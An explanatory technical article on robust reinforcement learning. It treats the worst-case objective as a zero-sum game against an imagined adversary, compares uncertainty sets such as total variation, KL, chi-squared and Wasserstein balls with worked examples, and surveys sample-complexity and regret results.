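# Minimax games as worst-case robustness objectives for reinforcement learning agents

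## The worst-case objective and the zero-sum game behind it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Engineers usually train the agent in one environment, often a simulator or a model fitted to past data, and then use it in another. The two never match exactly. For example, the floor may have less grip, a motor may be weaker, or a competitor may play differently. Worst-case, or robust, reinforcement learning deals with this mismatch by defining a set of environments the agent might face and training it to do as well as possible in whichever is worst for it. This is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent chooses how to behave, and an adversary, usually imaginary, chooses the environment to lower the agent's reward.

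### Decision processes and the nominal model

The standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a finite MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over states, the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and the reward r(s, a, s′) for that move. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

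A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general it may use everything the agent has observed so far, and it may randomise. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, and a deterministic one never flips a coin. A policy and a set of transition probabilities together produce a stream of rewards, and the discounted return is the expected sum

R(π, P) = E[ r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

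where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

If P is known, some stationary, deterministic policy is always optimal, and dynamic programming finds it. In practice, P comes from a finite record of past transitions or from a simulator, and the single best estimate of it is called the nominal model, P̂. The return depends on the entries of P̂ in a complicated way, so a policy that does well under P̂ may do badly under probabilities quite close to it. Choosing the option with the highest estimated payoff also introduces a systematic bias, because that option's estimate tends to be too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) gives it as a reason for robust methods. In a sequential problem, the mistaken belief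 persists through the whole planning period.

### Two objectives

There are two obvious ways to plan for more than one possible P. The average-case objective needs a probability distribution μ over environments, and picks the policy with the highest expected return under it:

maximise over π:  E[ R(π, P) ], with P drawn from μ

The max-min objective needs only a set U of environments, the uncertainty set, and picks the policy whose lowest return over that set is highest:

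maximise over π:  min over P in U of R(π, P)

The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case value. Engineers who use costs instead of rewards write the same objective as a minimax problem. If μ puts all its weight on P̂, or if U contains only P̂, both objectives reduce to ordinary planning in the nominal model.

What the max-min policy offers is a guarantee: in every member of U it earns at least its worst-case value. The average-case policy has no such floor, and Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, object that it is risk-neutral and assumes that the designer knows the distribution over model parameters. On the other side, the max-min objective ignores how likely each environment is. A one-in-a-million member of U counts for as much as the nominal model if it happens to be the worst. (A third possibility, regret, compares the policy's return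 in each environment with the best return available there.)

### An example with two routes

A delivery robot has to commit to one of two routes before it can see the road. Route A is short and exposed, and route B is longer and sheltered. The numbers are returns.

| | Dry | Icy | Expected return with a 5% chance of ice | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Route B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

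The average-case objective selects route A, since 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 is greater than 6. The max-min objective selects route B, since 6 is greater than 0. Randomising does not improve the worst case here, because a robot that takes route A with probability x earns 6 − 6x on ice, which is highest at x = 0.

How likely would ice have to be for the two objectives to agree? Let L be the return that the cautious option gives up in the good environment, and G the return that it gains in the bad one. If the bad environment has probability q, the bold option's expected advantage is

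(1 − q)L − qG

which is zero at the break-even probability

q* = L / (L + G)

For the two routes, L = 4 and G = 6, so q* = 0.4. Below a 40% chance of ice, route A has the higher expected return. At a 5% chance, the max-min robot gives up 3.5 units of expected return for its guarantee. Objections to max-min as a rule of choice usually start from cases like this. The fault is called over-conservatism, which means giving up return in likely environments to guard against unlikely or impossible ones.

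The formula depends only on the ratio of G to L, and a large enough ratio can remove the disagreement. Suppose that ice on route A wrecks the robot, for a return of −390 instead of 0. Then G is 396, q* falls to 0.01, and at a 5% chance of ice route B is optimal under both objectives. Worst-case and average-case planning lead to different choices when the bad outcome is both rare and bearable, but they can agree even at a small probability if the outcome is ruinous.

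The uncertainty set U matters just as much, because its boundary determines much of the caution in a worst-case policy. Suppose the designers are confident that the chance of ice is between 0 and 10%, and let the adversary choose any probability in that range. The worst-case value of route A is now 9, and route A is optimal under the max-min objective too. An average-case designer compares q* with the best estimate of q, whereas a max-min designer compares it with the largest q in U.

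### The game against the adversary

In this game, the agent's strategies are its policies and the adversary's strategies are the members of U. The agent receives R(π, P) and the adversary receives −R(π, P). The adversary, which many authors call "Nature", is just a way to express the inner minimum, so the game is useful even when nothing in the world opposes the agent. The agent chooses its policy first, and the adversary then picks an environment that stays the same for the whole episode.

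A best response is a strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. The agent's best response is an optimal policy for a given environment, and the adversary's is the environment in which a given policy earns least. A saddle point is a pair (π*, P*) in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The return at a saddle point is the value of the game. Karlin and Peres (2015) explain in *Game Theory, Alive* that the maximising player can guarantee an average win of at least this value, and the minimising player can guarantee an average loss of no more than this value, even when the players know each other's strategies.

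For the two routes, (B, icy) is a saddle point with value 6. Route B is the robot's best choice on ice, and the adversary cannot lower the return by changing the weather, because route B returns 6 in any weather. Dry weather is therefore also a best response to route B, but (B, dry) is not a saddle point, because the robot would switch to route A on a dry road. Similarly, Grand-Clément points out that in robust MDPs in general, at least one worst environment for the max-min policy belongs to a saddle point, but others may not.

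Exploitability measures how far a strategy's return falls below the game's value when the opponent responds as well as possible. The value here is 6. An adversary who sees the robot set off on route A will make it icy, which reduces the return to 0, so route A has an exploitability of 6. Route B has an exploitability of 0. The measure is best suited to settings where the adversary is a real opponent, as in poker.

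The adversary may randomise too. If it makes the road icy with probability q, the robot's best expected reward is the larger of 10(1 − q) and 6, which is 6 whenever q is at least 0.4. This threshold is the same break-even probability as before. The max-min robot therefore acts like an average-case robot that believes ice is at least 40% likely, and one way to judge how pessimistic it is is to consider whether that belief is defensible.

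### When the order of moves does not matter

In the max-min objective, the agent chooses first. If the adversary chooses first instead, the objective becomes the min-max, which is the minimum over P in U of the best return achievable in P. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so max-min is at most min-max. Formally, for any π and P, the worst-case value of π is at most R(π, P), which is at most the best return in P. When the two are equal, the order of moves makes no difference. Grand-Clément proves that, for a compact uncertainty set and stationary policies, equality holds exactly when a saddle point exists. In that case, any max-min policy forms a saddle point with any min-max environment.

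The max-min and min-max values can differ even in very small problems. One of his examples has a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, one of two actions leads to the good state and the other to the bad state. The agent then returns to the start, collecting a reward of 1 if it was in the good state. The uncertainty set contains two environments, which differ in which action leads to the good state. If the agent must use a stationary policy and takes the first action with probability x, it reaches the good state a fraction x of the time in one environment and 1 − x in the other. It can guarantee reaching the good state at most half the time, by choosing the two actions with equal probability. If the adversary has to commit first, the agent can take the right action and reach the good state every time. With γ = 0.9, the max-min is about 2.37 and the min-max is about 4.74.

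The gap closes when the adversary can also mix. We can allow this by adding to U every environment in which the first action leads to the good state with probability p between 0 and 1, and the second with probability 1 − p. The adversary can now choose p = 1/2, which makes the agent's choice irrelevant, and both orders of play give 2.37. The enlarged set is convex, meaning that any blend of two of its members is also a member.

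Convexity also affects whether the agent needs memory. Against the original pair of environments, an agent with memory can choose an action by coin toss on the first visit, see whether it was right, and play the right action from then on. Its return is about 4.29 in either environment, well above 2.37. If the adversary can also choose p = 1/2, the first visit reveals nothing useful, so memory doesn't help.

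Averaging returns over environments is a different problem from planning in the average environment, though the two are commonly confused. If a designer in the same example thinks the two original environments equally likely, the policy with memory earns 4.29 on average. But a designer who first averages the transition probabilities, and then plans in the resulting model with p = 1/2, will calculate 2.37 for every policy and see no reason for the agent to learn. The two problems coincide if nature redraws the transition probabilities independently at every step. If nature draws them only once, the average-case problem is in general intractable, even with two candidate environments, so the max-min objective is not always the harder one to compute.

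Grand-Clément shows that max-min equals min-max, and that a stationary policy is optimal among all policies, whenever the uncertainty set is compact (bounded and including its boundary), convex, and rectangular. Rectangular means that the adversary's choice of transition probabilities at one state does not restrict its choice at another. The optimal policy may have to randomise, as the coin-tossing agent does, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP.

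The classical minimax theorems do not deliver this result directly. They require a payoff that is concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's, and the discounted return is neither, because a change in the policy or the environment compounds over many steps. The proof works one decision at a time. Fix an estimate v(s′) of the value of each possible next state. The agent's expected payoff from a single step at state s is then

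Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

which is linear in the agent's action probabilities and linear in the adversary's transition probabilities, so that a minimax theorem does apply at each state. Rectangularity is what allows the adversary's separate choices to combine into a single environment that belongs to U. If the adversary may choose independently for each action as well as each state, even convexity becomes unnecessary: it can prepare the worst transition for every action in advance, without needing to know which one the agent will take. Real uncertainty is often less obliging, since one friction coefficient affects a robot in every state at once.

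### Origins

The mathematics begins with John von Neumann's 1928 proof that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a saddle point if the players may randomise. Émile Borel had conjectured the opposite eight years earlier, as the control theorist Tamer Başar recalls in an interview with Zhang (2019), *Challenges and opportunities facing game theory and control*. Abraham Wald brought worst-case choice into statistics. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper defined loss functions and both Bayes and minimax decision rules. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game* entry describes the game that grew out of this work, in which nature chooses a random process, the statistician chooses a decision rule, and nature's payoff is the statistician's expected loss. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, then let the players' actions move the game from state to state. Solan and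 Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game and credit Shapley with proving that it has a stationary equilibrium. Satia and Lave noticed the connection between these games and robust MDPs in 1973, in the first paper on robust MDPs. The modern form of the subject dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui extended dynamic programming to rectangular uncertainty sets.

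Control engineers reached the same idea by a different route. Rufus Isaacs developed differential games, which run in continuous time, at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, but the work was classified, which delayed his book until 1965. H-infinity control, which designs controllers that keep errors small under any disturbance of limited size, later turned out to be a zero-sum dynamic game against what Başar calls a "fictitious adversary". Morimoto and Doya applied this game to reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper with a 2005 journal version. They treated a modelling error as a disturbance, because a system that departs from its model behaves as though something had pushed it. An "actor" learns the control input while a "disturber" learns the most harmful push, and the disturber's score includes a penalty for the size of the push.

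They tested the method on a pendulum that the controller had to swing upright. In a simplified linear version, the learned value function matched the analytic solution from H-infinity theory. In the full problem, they trained a robust and a standard controller on a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested both on a 3 kg pendulum with a coefficient of 0.3. The robust controller still swung it up and the standard one failed, but the standard controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum. A test on one altered pendulum is weak evidence for robustness in general, but it shows the same trade-off as the two routes. Pinto and colleagues later applied the same idea to simulated walking and swimming robots, with neural networks for both players.

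## How the set of possible environments is specified

The two-route example had one unknown, the chance of ice, so its uncertainty set was an interval. A realistic environment has a separate next-state distribution for every state and action, and the designers must decide which alternatives to the nominal model the adversary may choose. They can define these alternatives by varying the physical quantities that produce the transitions, or by limiting the distance from the nominal transition probabilities.

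### Ranges of physical parameters

Roboticists usually think in terms of masses, friction coefficients and delays. If θ is a list of such numbers and P_θ is the simulator's transition model with those settings, the uncertainty set is

U = { P_θ : θ in Θ }

where Θ might be "mass between 1 and 3 kg, friction coefficient between 0.01 and 0.3". This particular Θ contains both of the pendulums that Morimoto and Doya used, and every combination in between. It contains no pendulum with a bent rod or a slow motor, because no value of θ produces one. A parameter range excludes any error in the simulator's equations, and widening the range does not change that.

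Such sets are realistic but usually not rectangular, so the dynamic programming methods from 2005 do not apply to them directly. Ou and Bi describe several compromises. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem make the transition probabilities a linear function of θ plus a constant, and confine θ to a region bounded by planes and ellipsoids. Black and colleagues let the adversary change only the parameters of a known family of distributions. For example, if a shop models daily demand as a Poisson variable, the adversary can change the mean but cannot add a day of panic buying.

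Satia and Lave's original version leaves out the physics and puts a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability:

p_low(s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ p_high(s′), with the p(s′) summing to 1

An unforeseen next state is possible only if the upper bound on its probability is above zero. Osogami's variant, which Ou and Bi also cover, needs only one number, α, between 0 and 1, and caps each probability at 1/α times its nominal value. With α = 0.5, the adversary can double any nominal probability, but a state with a nominal probability of zero remains impossible.

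### Balls around the nominal model

Grand-Clément notes that in applications the set typically consists of all models within some distance of an empirical estimate. For one state and action, the ball of radius ρ around the nominal next-state distribution p̂ contains every distribution p whose distance from p̂ is at most ρ. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) analyses four common choices of distance.

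**Total variation (TV)** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, p̂) = ½ Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)|

The adversary can move up to ρ of probability from any next states to any others. It does the most damage by moving that probability from the highest-value next states to the lowest-value state in the whole state space, even if the nominal model gives that transition zero probability. This can be too pessimistic, since a robot cannot jump to the far side of a building. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) therefore restricts its TV ball to next states that have positive nominal probability.

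**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** is the average log-ratio of the two distributions, with the average taken under p:

KL(p ‖ p̂) = Σ p(s′) log [ p(s′) / p̂(s′) ]

**Chi-squared divergence** divides each squared difference by the nominal probability:

χ²(p ‖ p̂) = Σ [ p(s′) − p̂(s′) ]² / p̂(s′)

The KL and chi-squared divergences both allow re-weighting of outcomes that have nonzero probability under the nominal model. Chi-squared penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outcomes much more heavily. For example, raising an outcome's probability from 0.001 to 1 requires a radius of 6.9 under KL and 999 under chi-squared.

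**Wasserstein distance** depends on how far apart the states are. It is the lowest cost of rearranging p̂ into p, when moving a unit of probability from state x to state y costs the distance d(x, y):

W₁(p, p̂) = min Σ κ(x, y) d(x, y)

where κ(x, y) is the amount moved from x to y, and the minimum is over all plans that turn p̂ into p. Suppose that the model predicts that a robot will stop at exactly 1.00 m and it always stops at 1.01 m. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01 m, but the TV distance is 1, the highest possible, and the KL divergence is infinite. Small systematic offsets of this kind are therefore a natural use for Wasserstein balls, provided that the designers can define a sensible distance between states. At radius 0, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) points out, only the nominal distribution remains, while a radius as large as the greatest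 distance between two states lets the adversary make any single outcome certain.

The four balls behave differently in a small example where a delivery robot crosses a bridge. Under the nominal model, the robot has a 90% chance of arriving on time, worth 10, and a 10% chance of arriving late, worth 6, so the expected value is 9.6. A third state, "in the river", is worth 0 and has nominal probability zero. For the Wasserstein distance, "on time" and "late" are 1 apart, and the river is 5 from "on time" and 4 from "late".

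| Ball | Worst expected value at radius 0.1 | Worst expected value at any radius | Radius that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.60 | 0 | 1 |
| KL | 8.97 | 6 | 2.30 |
| Chi-squared | 9.22 | 6 | 9 |
| Wasserstein | 9.20 | 0 | 4.9 |

Huang and colleagues warn that equal radii do not mean equal caution under different distances, so a designer cannot reuse a value of ρ with a different distance. The third column matters more because it shows that the robot never falls into the river under KL or chi-squared.

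### Events that the nominal model rules out

If p(s′) is positive and p̂(s′) is zero, the ratio inside the logarithm in the KL formula is infinite, and so is the divergence. A KL set of any finite radius therefore excludes p. A chi-squared set also excludes it, because the chi-squared formula divides by p̂(s′) too.

Enlarging a KL ball also has no effect beyond a certain radius. Let p_min be the smallest positive probability in the nominal model. Any distribution that uses only nominally possible next states has a KL divergence of at most log(1/p_min), so a ball of that radius contains all of them. In the bridge example, p_min is 0.1 and log 10 is 2.30. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* that from this radius on, the agent plans for the worst path that the nominal model allows.

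This blind spot is serious when p̂ comes from raw frequencies. An event with a true probability of 1 in 2,000 has a 61% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, in which case a KL ball of any radius around those frequencies excludes the true distribution. The problem is worse for continuous quantities, because the empirical distribution puts all its probability on the recorded values, to which a continuous distribution assigns probability zero. A KL ball around the empirical distribution then contains the true one with probability zero. For this reason, *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) uses Wasserstein balls instead. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) also uses them, to protect against rare events.

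Designers can keep the KL ball by assigning the missing event a small nominal probability. If the river gets 0.001, a ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary raise it to about 3.7%. They can also reverse the divergence and use KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ρ, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls a likelihood set and traces in robust MDPs to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. Moving a total probability u to next states with zero nominal probability then gives a divergence of −log(1 − u), so a radius of 0.1 allows u up to 9.5%. However, the reversed set excludes any model in which a nominally possible outcome becomes impossible. In a numerical test, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) also found that the reversed set's worst cases had unrealistic spikes at the edge of the range, and judged the Wasserstein worst cases more plausible.

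None of these remedies covers an event that is missing from the state space. For example, a TV or Wasserstein adversary can put the robot in the river only if the state space includes the river.

### A radius from data

If the nominal model comes from recorded transitions, the radius can be set using a statistical bound, usually on the L1 distance, ‖p̂ − p‖₁ = Σ |p̂(s′) − p(s′)|, which is twice the TV distance. Suppose one state-action pair has m possible next states and n independent recorded transitions, and p is now the true distribution.

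The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which p̂ overstates the probability of any group of next states. For one group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an overstatement of ε/2 or more to exp(−nε²/2). There are 2^m − 2 groups to check, leaving out the empty group and the group of all next states, whose probabilities are never wrong. Adding up their chances of error gives

Pr( ‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^m − 2) exp(−nε²/2)

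*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) sets the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error probability δ and solves for the radius:

ε = √[ (2/n) log( (2^m − 2)/δ ) ]

With m = 5 next states, 1,000 samples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), (2^m − 2)/δ is 30/0.05 = 600. The natural logarithm of 600 is about 6.40, so ε is √(2 × 6.40/1,000) = √0.0128, or about 0.11. The adversary can then move up to about 5.7% of the probability at this state-action pair, which is half of ε. Halving ε takes four times as much data.

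That confidence applies to a single pair. A problem with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 pairs, and if each ball has a 5% chance of excluding the true distribution, as many as 25 balls will do so on average. The standard correction is the union bound, under which the chance that at least one ball excludes the true distribution is at most the sum of the individual chances. Giving each pair an error probability of δ/500 keeps the total at or below δ. With 5 next states and 1,000 samples for every pair, this raises the radius from 0.11 to 0.16. The increase is modest because the number of pairs appears only inside a logarithm.

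The number of possible next states matters much more. If the designers cannot rule out any of the 100 states as a next state, the radius in the same problem is about 0.40. To keep the radius fixed, the samples per pair must grow roughly in proportion to the number of possible next states. The number of pairs grows too, so the whole dataset must grow about quadratically with the number of states, as *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) observes. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) used knowledge of which transitions are possible to assign less of the error allowance, or none, to some pairs. Together with tighter intervals for individual probabilities, this reduced the samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

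*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives state-action pairs with no data a radius of 2, the largest possible L1 distance between two distributions, so the adversary may choose any distribution for them. It also divides the error allowance among all possible visit counts, because an agent that gathers its own data influences how often it visits each pair.

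For the reversed KL set, *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) sets the radius to the 1 − δ quantile of a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. With the same 5 next states and 1,000 samples, the radius is 9.49/2000, or about 0.0047. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds L1 distance in terms of KL divergence, this set fits inside an L1 ball of radius 0.10, slightly smaller than the 0.11 above. However, the set's 95% coverage is exact only in the limit of unlimited data.

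### A conditional guarantee

The floor that a policy has in every member of U becomes a conditional statement about the true environment, P⁰:

if P⁰ is in U, then R(π, P⁰) ≥ min over P in U of R(π, P)

The guarantee holds if U contains the true environment P⁰. When U comes from random data, Grand-Clément makes the guarantee probabilistic. The max-min policy earns at least its worst-case value with a probability no smaller than the probability that U contains P⁰. If U is a 95% confidence set, the policy therefore has at least a 95% chance of earning that value or more.

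The guarantee holds if the ball contains P⁰, but Petrik and Russell show that a weaker condition is enough. At each state, the worst expected value of the next state over the ball must be no higher than the true one, when both use the policy's own robust value estimates. Confidence sets give a guarantee for every policy and every value function at once, which Petrik and Russell consider needlessly conservative when the designers will deploy only one policy. Their method uses Bayesian samples of the transition probabilities to build smaller sets around the value functions that matter for that policy.

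The probability also accounts only for sampling error. A million samples from last year's warehouse would make the L1 ball tiny, but it would still be centred on an estimate of last year's dynamics, so the 95% figure does not apply if the floor has been resurfaced since. Huang and colleagues therefore separate the error in estimating the nominal model from the protection that the radius adds on purpose. They treat the radius as a modelling choice and do not claim that the ball contains the true model. In its simulated experiments with a mismatched model, *Scalable Robust MCTS* uses a radius chosen to contain the true slip probability, which is known in simulation but would not be known for a real floor.

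### How fast the return can fall outside the set

If P⁰ lies just outside U, the conditional guarantee does not apply, but the return cannot fall arbitrarily far, because the simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002) bounds the difference between a policy's returns in two similar environments.

Take an environment P in U and an environment P′ outside it. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, depend only on the state and action, and are the same in both. Under a stationary policy π, let the next-state distributions of P and P′ differ by at most ε in L1 distance at every state. Write V(s) and V′(s) for the policy's expected returns from state s in P and P′, and D for the largest difference between them. Since the immediate rewards cancel,

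V(s) − V′(s) = γ Σ [ P(s′) − P′(s′) ] V(s′) + γ Σ P′(s′) [ V(s′) − V′(s′) ]

The second term is at most γD. In the first, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The differences P(s′) − P′(s′) sum to zero, so subtracting the midpoint of that range from V changes nothing, and the term is at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). Therefore D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, which rearranges to

D ≤ γε / ( 2(1 − γ)² )

The return in P is at least the worst-case value over U, so the return in P′ is at least that value minus this bound.

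The squared factor in the denominator makes the bound weak for far-sighted agents. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace part of the weakness to the proof, which counts a fresh ε of misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the two state distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of it survives each step, and this leads to the sharper bound

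D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/( 1 − γ(1 − ε/2) )

With ε = 0.02, meaning that 1% of the probability is in the wrong place at each step, the two bounds are:

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible return | Largest loss, simulation lemma | Largest loss, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At γ = 0.999, the original lemma allows a loss ten times larger than the highest possible return. The sharper bound never exceeds that return but still allows a loss of 91% of it. This bound cannot be tightened further, because Lobel and Parr give an example that meets it exactly. In one environment, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the other, it has an ε/2 chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with reward 0. At γ = 0.99, the agent's effective horizon is about 100 steps, and a 1% chance of that move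 at each step halves its return.

Few environments are this harsh, so actual losses are often much smaller than the bound. But an L1 error of 0.11, which 1,000 samples cannot rule out, could still lose the agent up to a third of the highest possible return at γ = 0.9, and about 85% of it at γ = 0.99. Both figures assume that nothing outside the set has a reward below 0. If an unmodelled state has a far lower reward, such as the −390 for wrecking the robot on route A, the reward range must include it, and the bound grows in proportion to the range.

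## Learning a robust policy from limited data

Designers rarely know the nominal model exactly. The agent usually has only samples from it, taken from simulator runs or a log of past transitions. It must use these samples to find a policy with a high worst-case value over a ball of environments, even though all the data come from the nominal model at the ball's centre.

### Estimating the worst case from nominal samples

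Robust dynamic programming repeats one calculation, called a backup. For each state and action, it adds the immediate reward to γ times the lowest expected next value that the adversary can arrange. Computing this directly means searching over every next-state distribution in the ball. Duality reduces the search to a single number, α. For a total variation (TV) ball of radius ρ around p̂, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

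min over p in the ball of E_p[V] = max over α of { E_p̂[ min(V, α) ] − ρ(α − min V) }

where V is the value of the next state, min V is the lowest value of any state, and α lies between the lowest and highest values. In the bridge example, with ρ = 0.1, the best α is 10, and the formula gives 9.6 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.6, as in the table of worst cases. The only expectation on the right is under the nominal distribution, so samples from the nominal environment are enough to estimate it. The chi-squared dual has a similar form, but subtracts √ρ times the standard deviation of the capped values.

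The usual method is to count transitions, use the observed frequencies as p̂, and repeat the backup until the values settle. Averaging the results from many tiny batches does not work, because the worst case is not a linear function of p̂. For example, a KL ball around a single recorded outcome contains only that outcome, so single-sample estimates in the bridge example would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. This is the nominal value, while the true KL worst case at radius 0.1 is 8.97.

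### How many samples robustness needs

Suppose the agent can query a simulator at any state and action. It wants a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible from every state, so ε is now a shortfall in return. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues found that how the number needed for robust learning compares with this depends on the shape of the ball.

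| Uncertainty set | Radius ρ | Order of samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 0 | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| TV | up to 1 − γ | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| TV | between 1 − γ and 1 | SA / ((1 − γ)²ρε²) |
| Chi-squared | about 1 | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| KL | below both (1 − γ)² and p_min | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| KL | from 1 to log(1/p_min), if p_min ≥ 1 − γ | SA e^ρ / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| KL | log(1/p_min) or more | SA / p_min |

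Under TV, robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, it needs about a tenth as many. This is because a TV adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability ρ at every step, so the advantage of being in a good state lasts only about 1/ρ steps. The values of different states are therefore closer together, and sampling noise matters less. Needing fewer samples does not make the resulting policy better. At ρ = 1, the set contains every possible distribution, so the agent needs no samples, but its guarantee is close to worthless.

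For chi-squared balls, Shi and colleagues prove that SA(1 + ρ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples are enough at any radius ρ. At a radius of about 1, this matches the lower bound and exceeds the requirement for non-robust learning by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. A chi-squared adversary of radius 1 can raise an outcome's probability from 0.01% to about 1%, so the worst case can depend heavily on outcomes that rarely appear in the samples.

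The KL rows come from Wang and colleagues, who give the first lower bounds that cover every radius. Unlike earlier KL bounds, their upper bound returns to the ordinary requirement as the radius shrinks. For radii in the middle range, their upper and lower bounds match in some cases but can differ by a factor of up to the larger of 1/(1 − γ) and (1 − γ)/p_min.

Once ρ reaches log(1/p_min) and the agent plans for the worst possible path, the backup becomes

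Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min V(s′), over next states s′ with positive nominal probability

The exact probabilities no longer matter, so the number of samples needed does not depend on ε. The agent only has to see each possible transition once. If the rarest transition has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the agent will miss it 37% of the time with 1,000 samples and 0.7% of the time with 5,000.

### Learning online in one environment

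An agent that learns by trial and error sees only the states that its own actions lead to in the training environment, but the worst case may involve others. Work on this *online* setting, such as *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), measures progress by cumulative robust regret. This is the gap between the best achievable worst-case value and the current policy's worst-case value, summed over K episodes. The average gap shrinks towards zero if this total grows like √K, but not if it grows in proportion to K.

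Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove that regret must sometimes grow in proportion to K. For TV balls and episodes of H steps, every algorithm has a regret of order ρHK on at least one problem. To see why, suppose that in the bridge example only one direction, left or right, leads from the river to the bank, and that the robot never falls in during training. A TV adversary can still put it in the river with probability ρ. The training data look the same whichever direction is correct, so the robot can only guess. If it had a simulator that accepted any query, it could start in the river and try both directions.

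Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that in some state even the best robust policy earns nothing. The TV adversary then does the most damage by sending the agent to that state, where there is nothing to learn because no action makes a difference. In the dual formula, min V is 0. With this assumption, they find a near-optimal policy using on the order of min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/ε² samples. They apply the result to stock control, where an absorbing emergency state meets the condition.

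KL and chi-squared adversaries cannot send the agent to states that are impossible in training, but they can make rare states common. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure this with the supremal visitation ratio, C, which is the largest factor by which the worst-case environment raises the probability of visiting any state, over all policies and time steps. Their algorithm's regret over K episodes grows like √(CK), and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on C and K. In their hard examples with A actions, C is 2^(2A), or about a million for ten actions.

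Ghosh, Atia and Wang, in *ORVIT* (2026), argue that nobody can check the size of C in advance, and give regret bounds that do not depend on it. For chi-squared balls, their bound is of order √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK). For KL balls it is √(H⁴ exp(2H²)SAK/(p_min ρ²)), which grows slowly with K but is too large to be useful for long episodes, since exp(2H²) is already about 10⁸⁷ at H = 10.

The chi-squared bound is hard to reconcile with a chain of rare events. Suppose the agent reaches a critical state only after three consecutive transitions, each with nominal probability 1/(1 + ρ). A chi-squared adversary of radius ρ can make all three certain. In training, however, the agent reaches that state only about once in (1 + ρ)³ episodes, and until then it has to guess what to do there. Its regret over that period is therefore of order (1 + ρ)³, but the bound allows only (1 + ρ)² if S, A and H are fixed.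 For large enough ρ, the bound fails unless something limits how rare transitions compound, as C does.

The experiments in *ORVIT* used much smaller radii, 0.05 for chi-squared and 0.1 for KL. On a gambling problem and a small grid world called Frozen Lake, the algorithm had lower robust regret than both He and colleagues' method and a non-robust learner. These results support using the algorithm for small shifts, but the experiments did not test it on the long chains that make exploration hard.

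### Transitions that change every episode

So far, the training environment has stayed fixed while the agent prepared for a different one. In a separate problem, an adversary chooses new transition probabilities for every training episode, and the agent's regret depends on the environments it encounters. Earlier regret bounds were of order √K plus the total change, which can grow in proportion to K.

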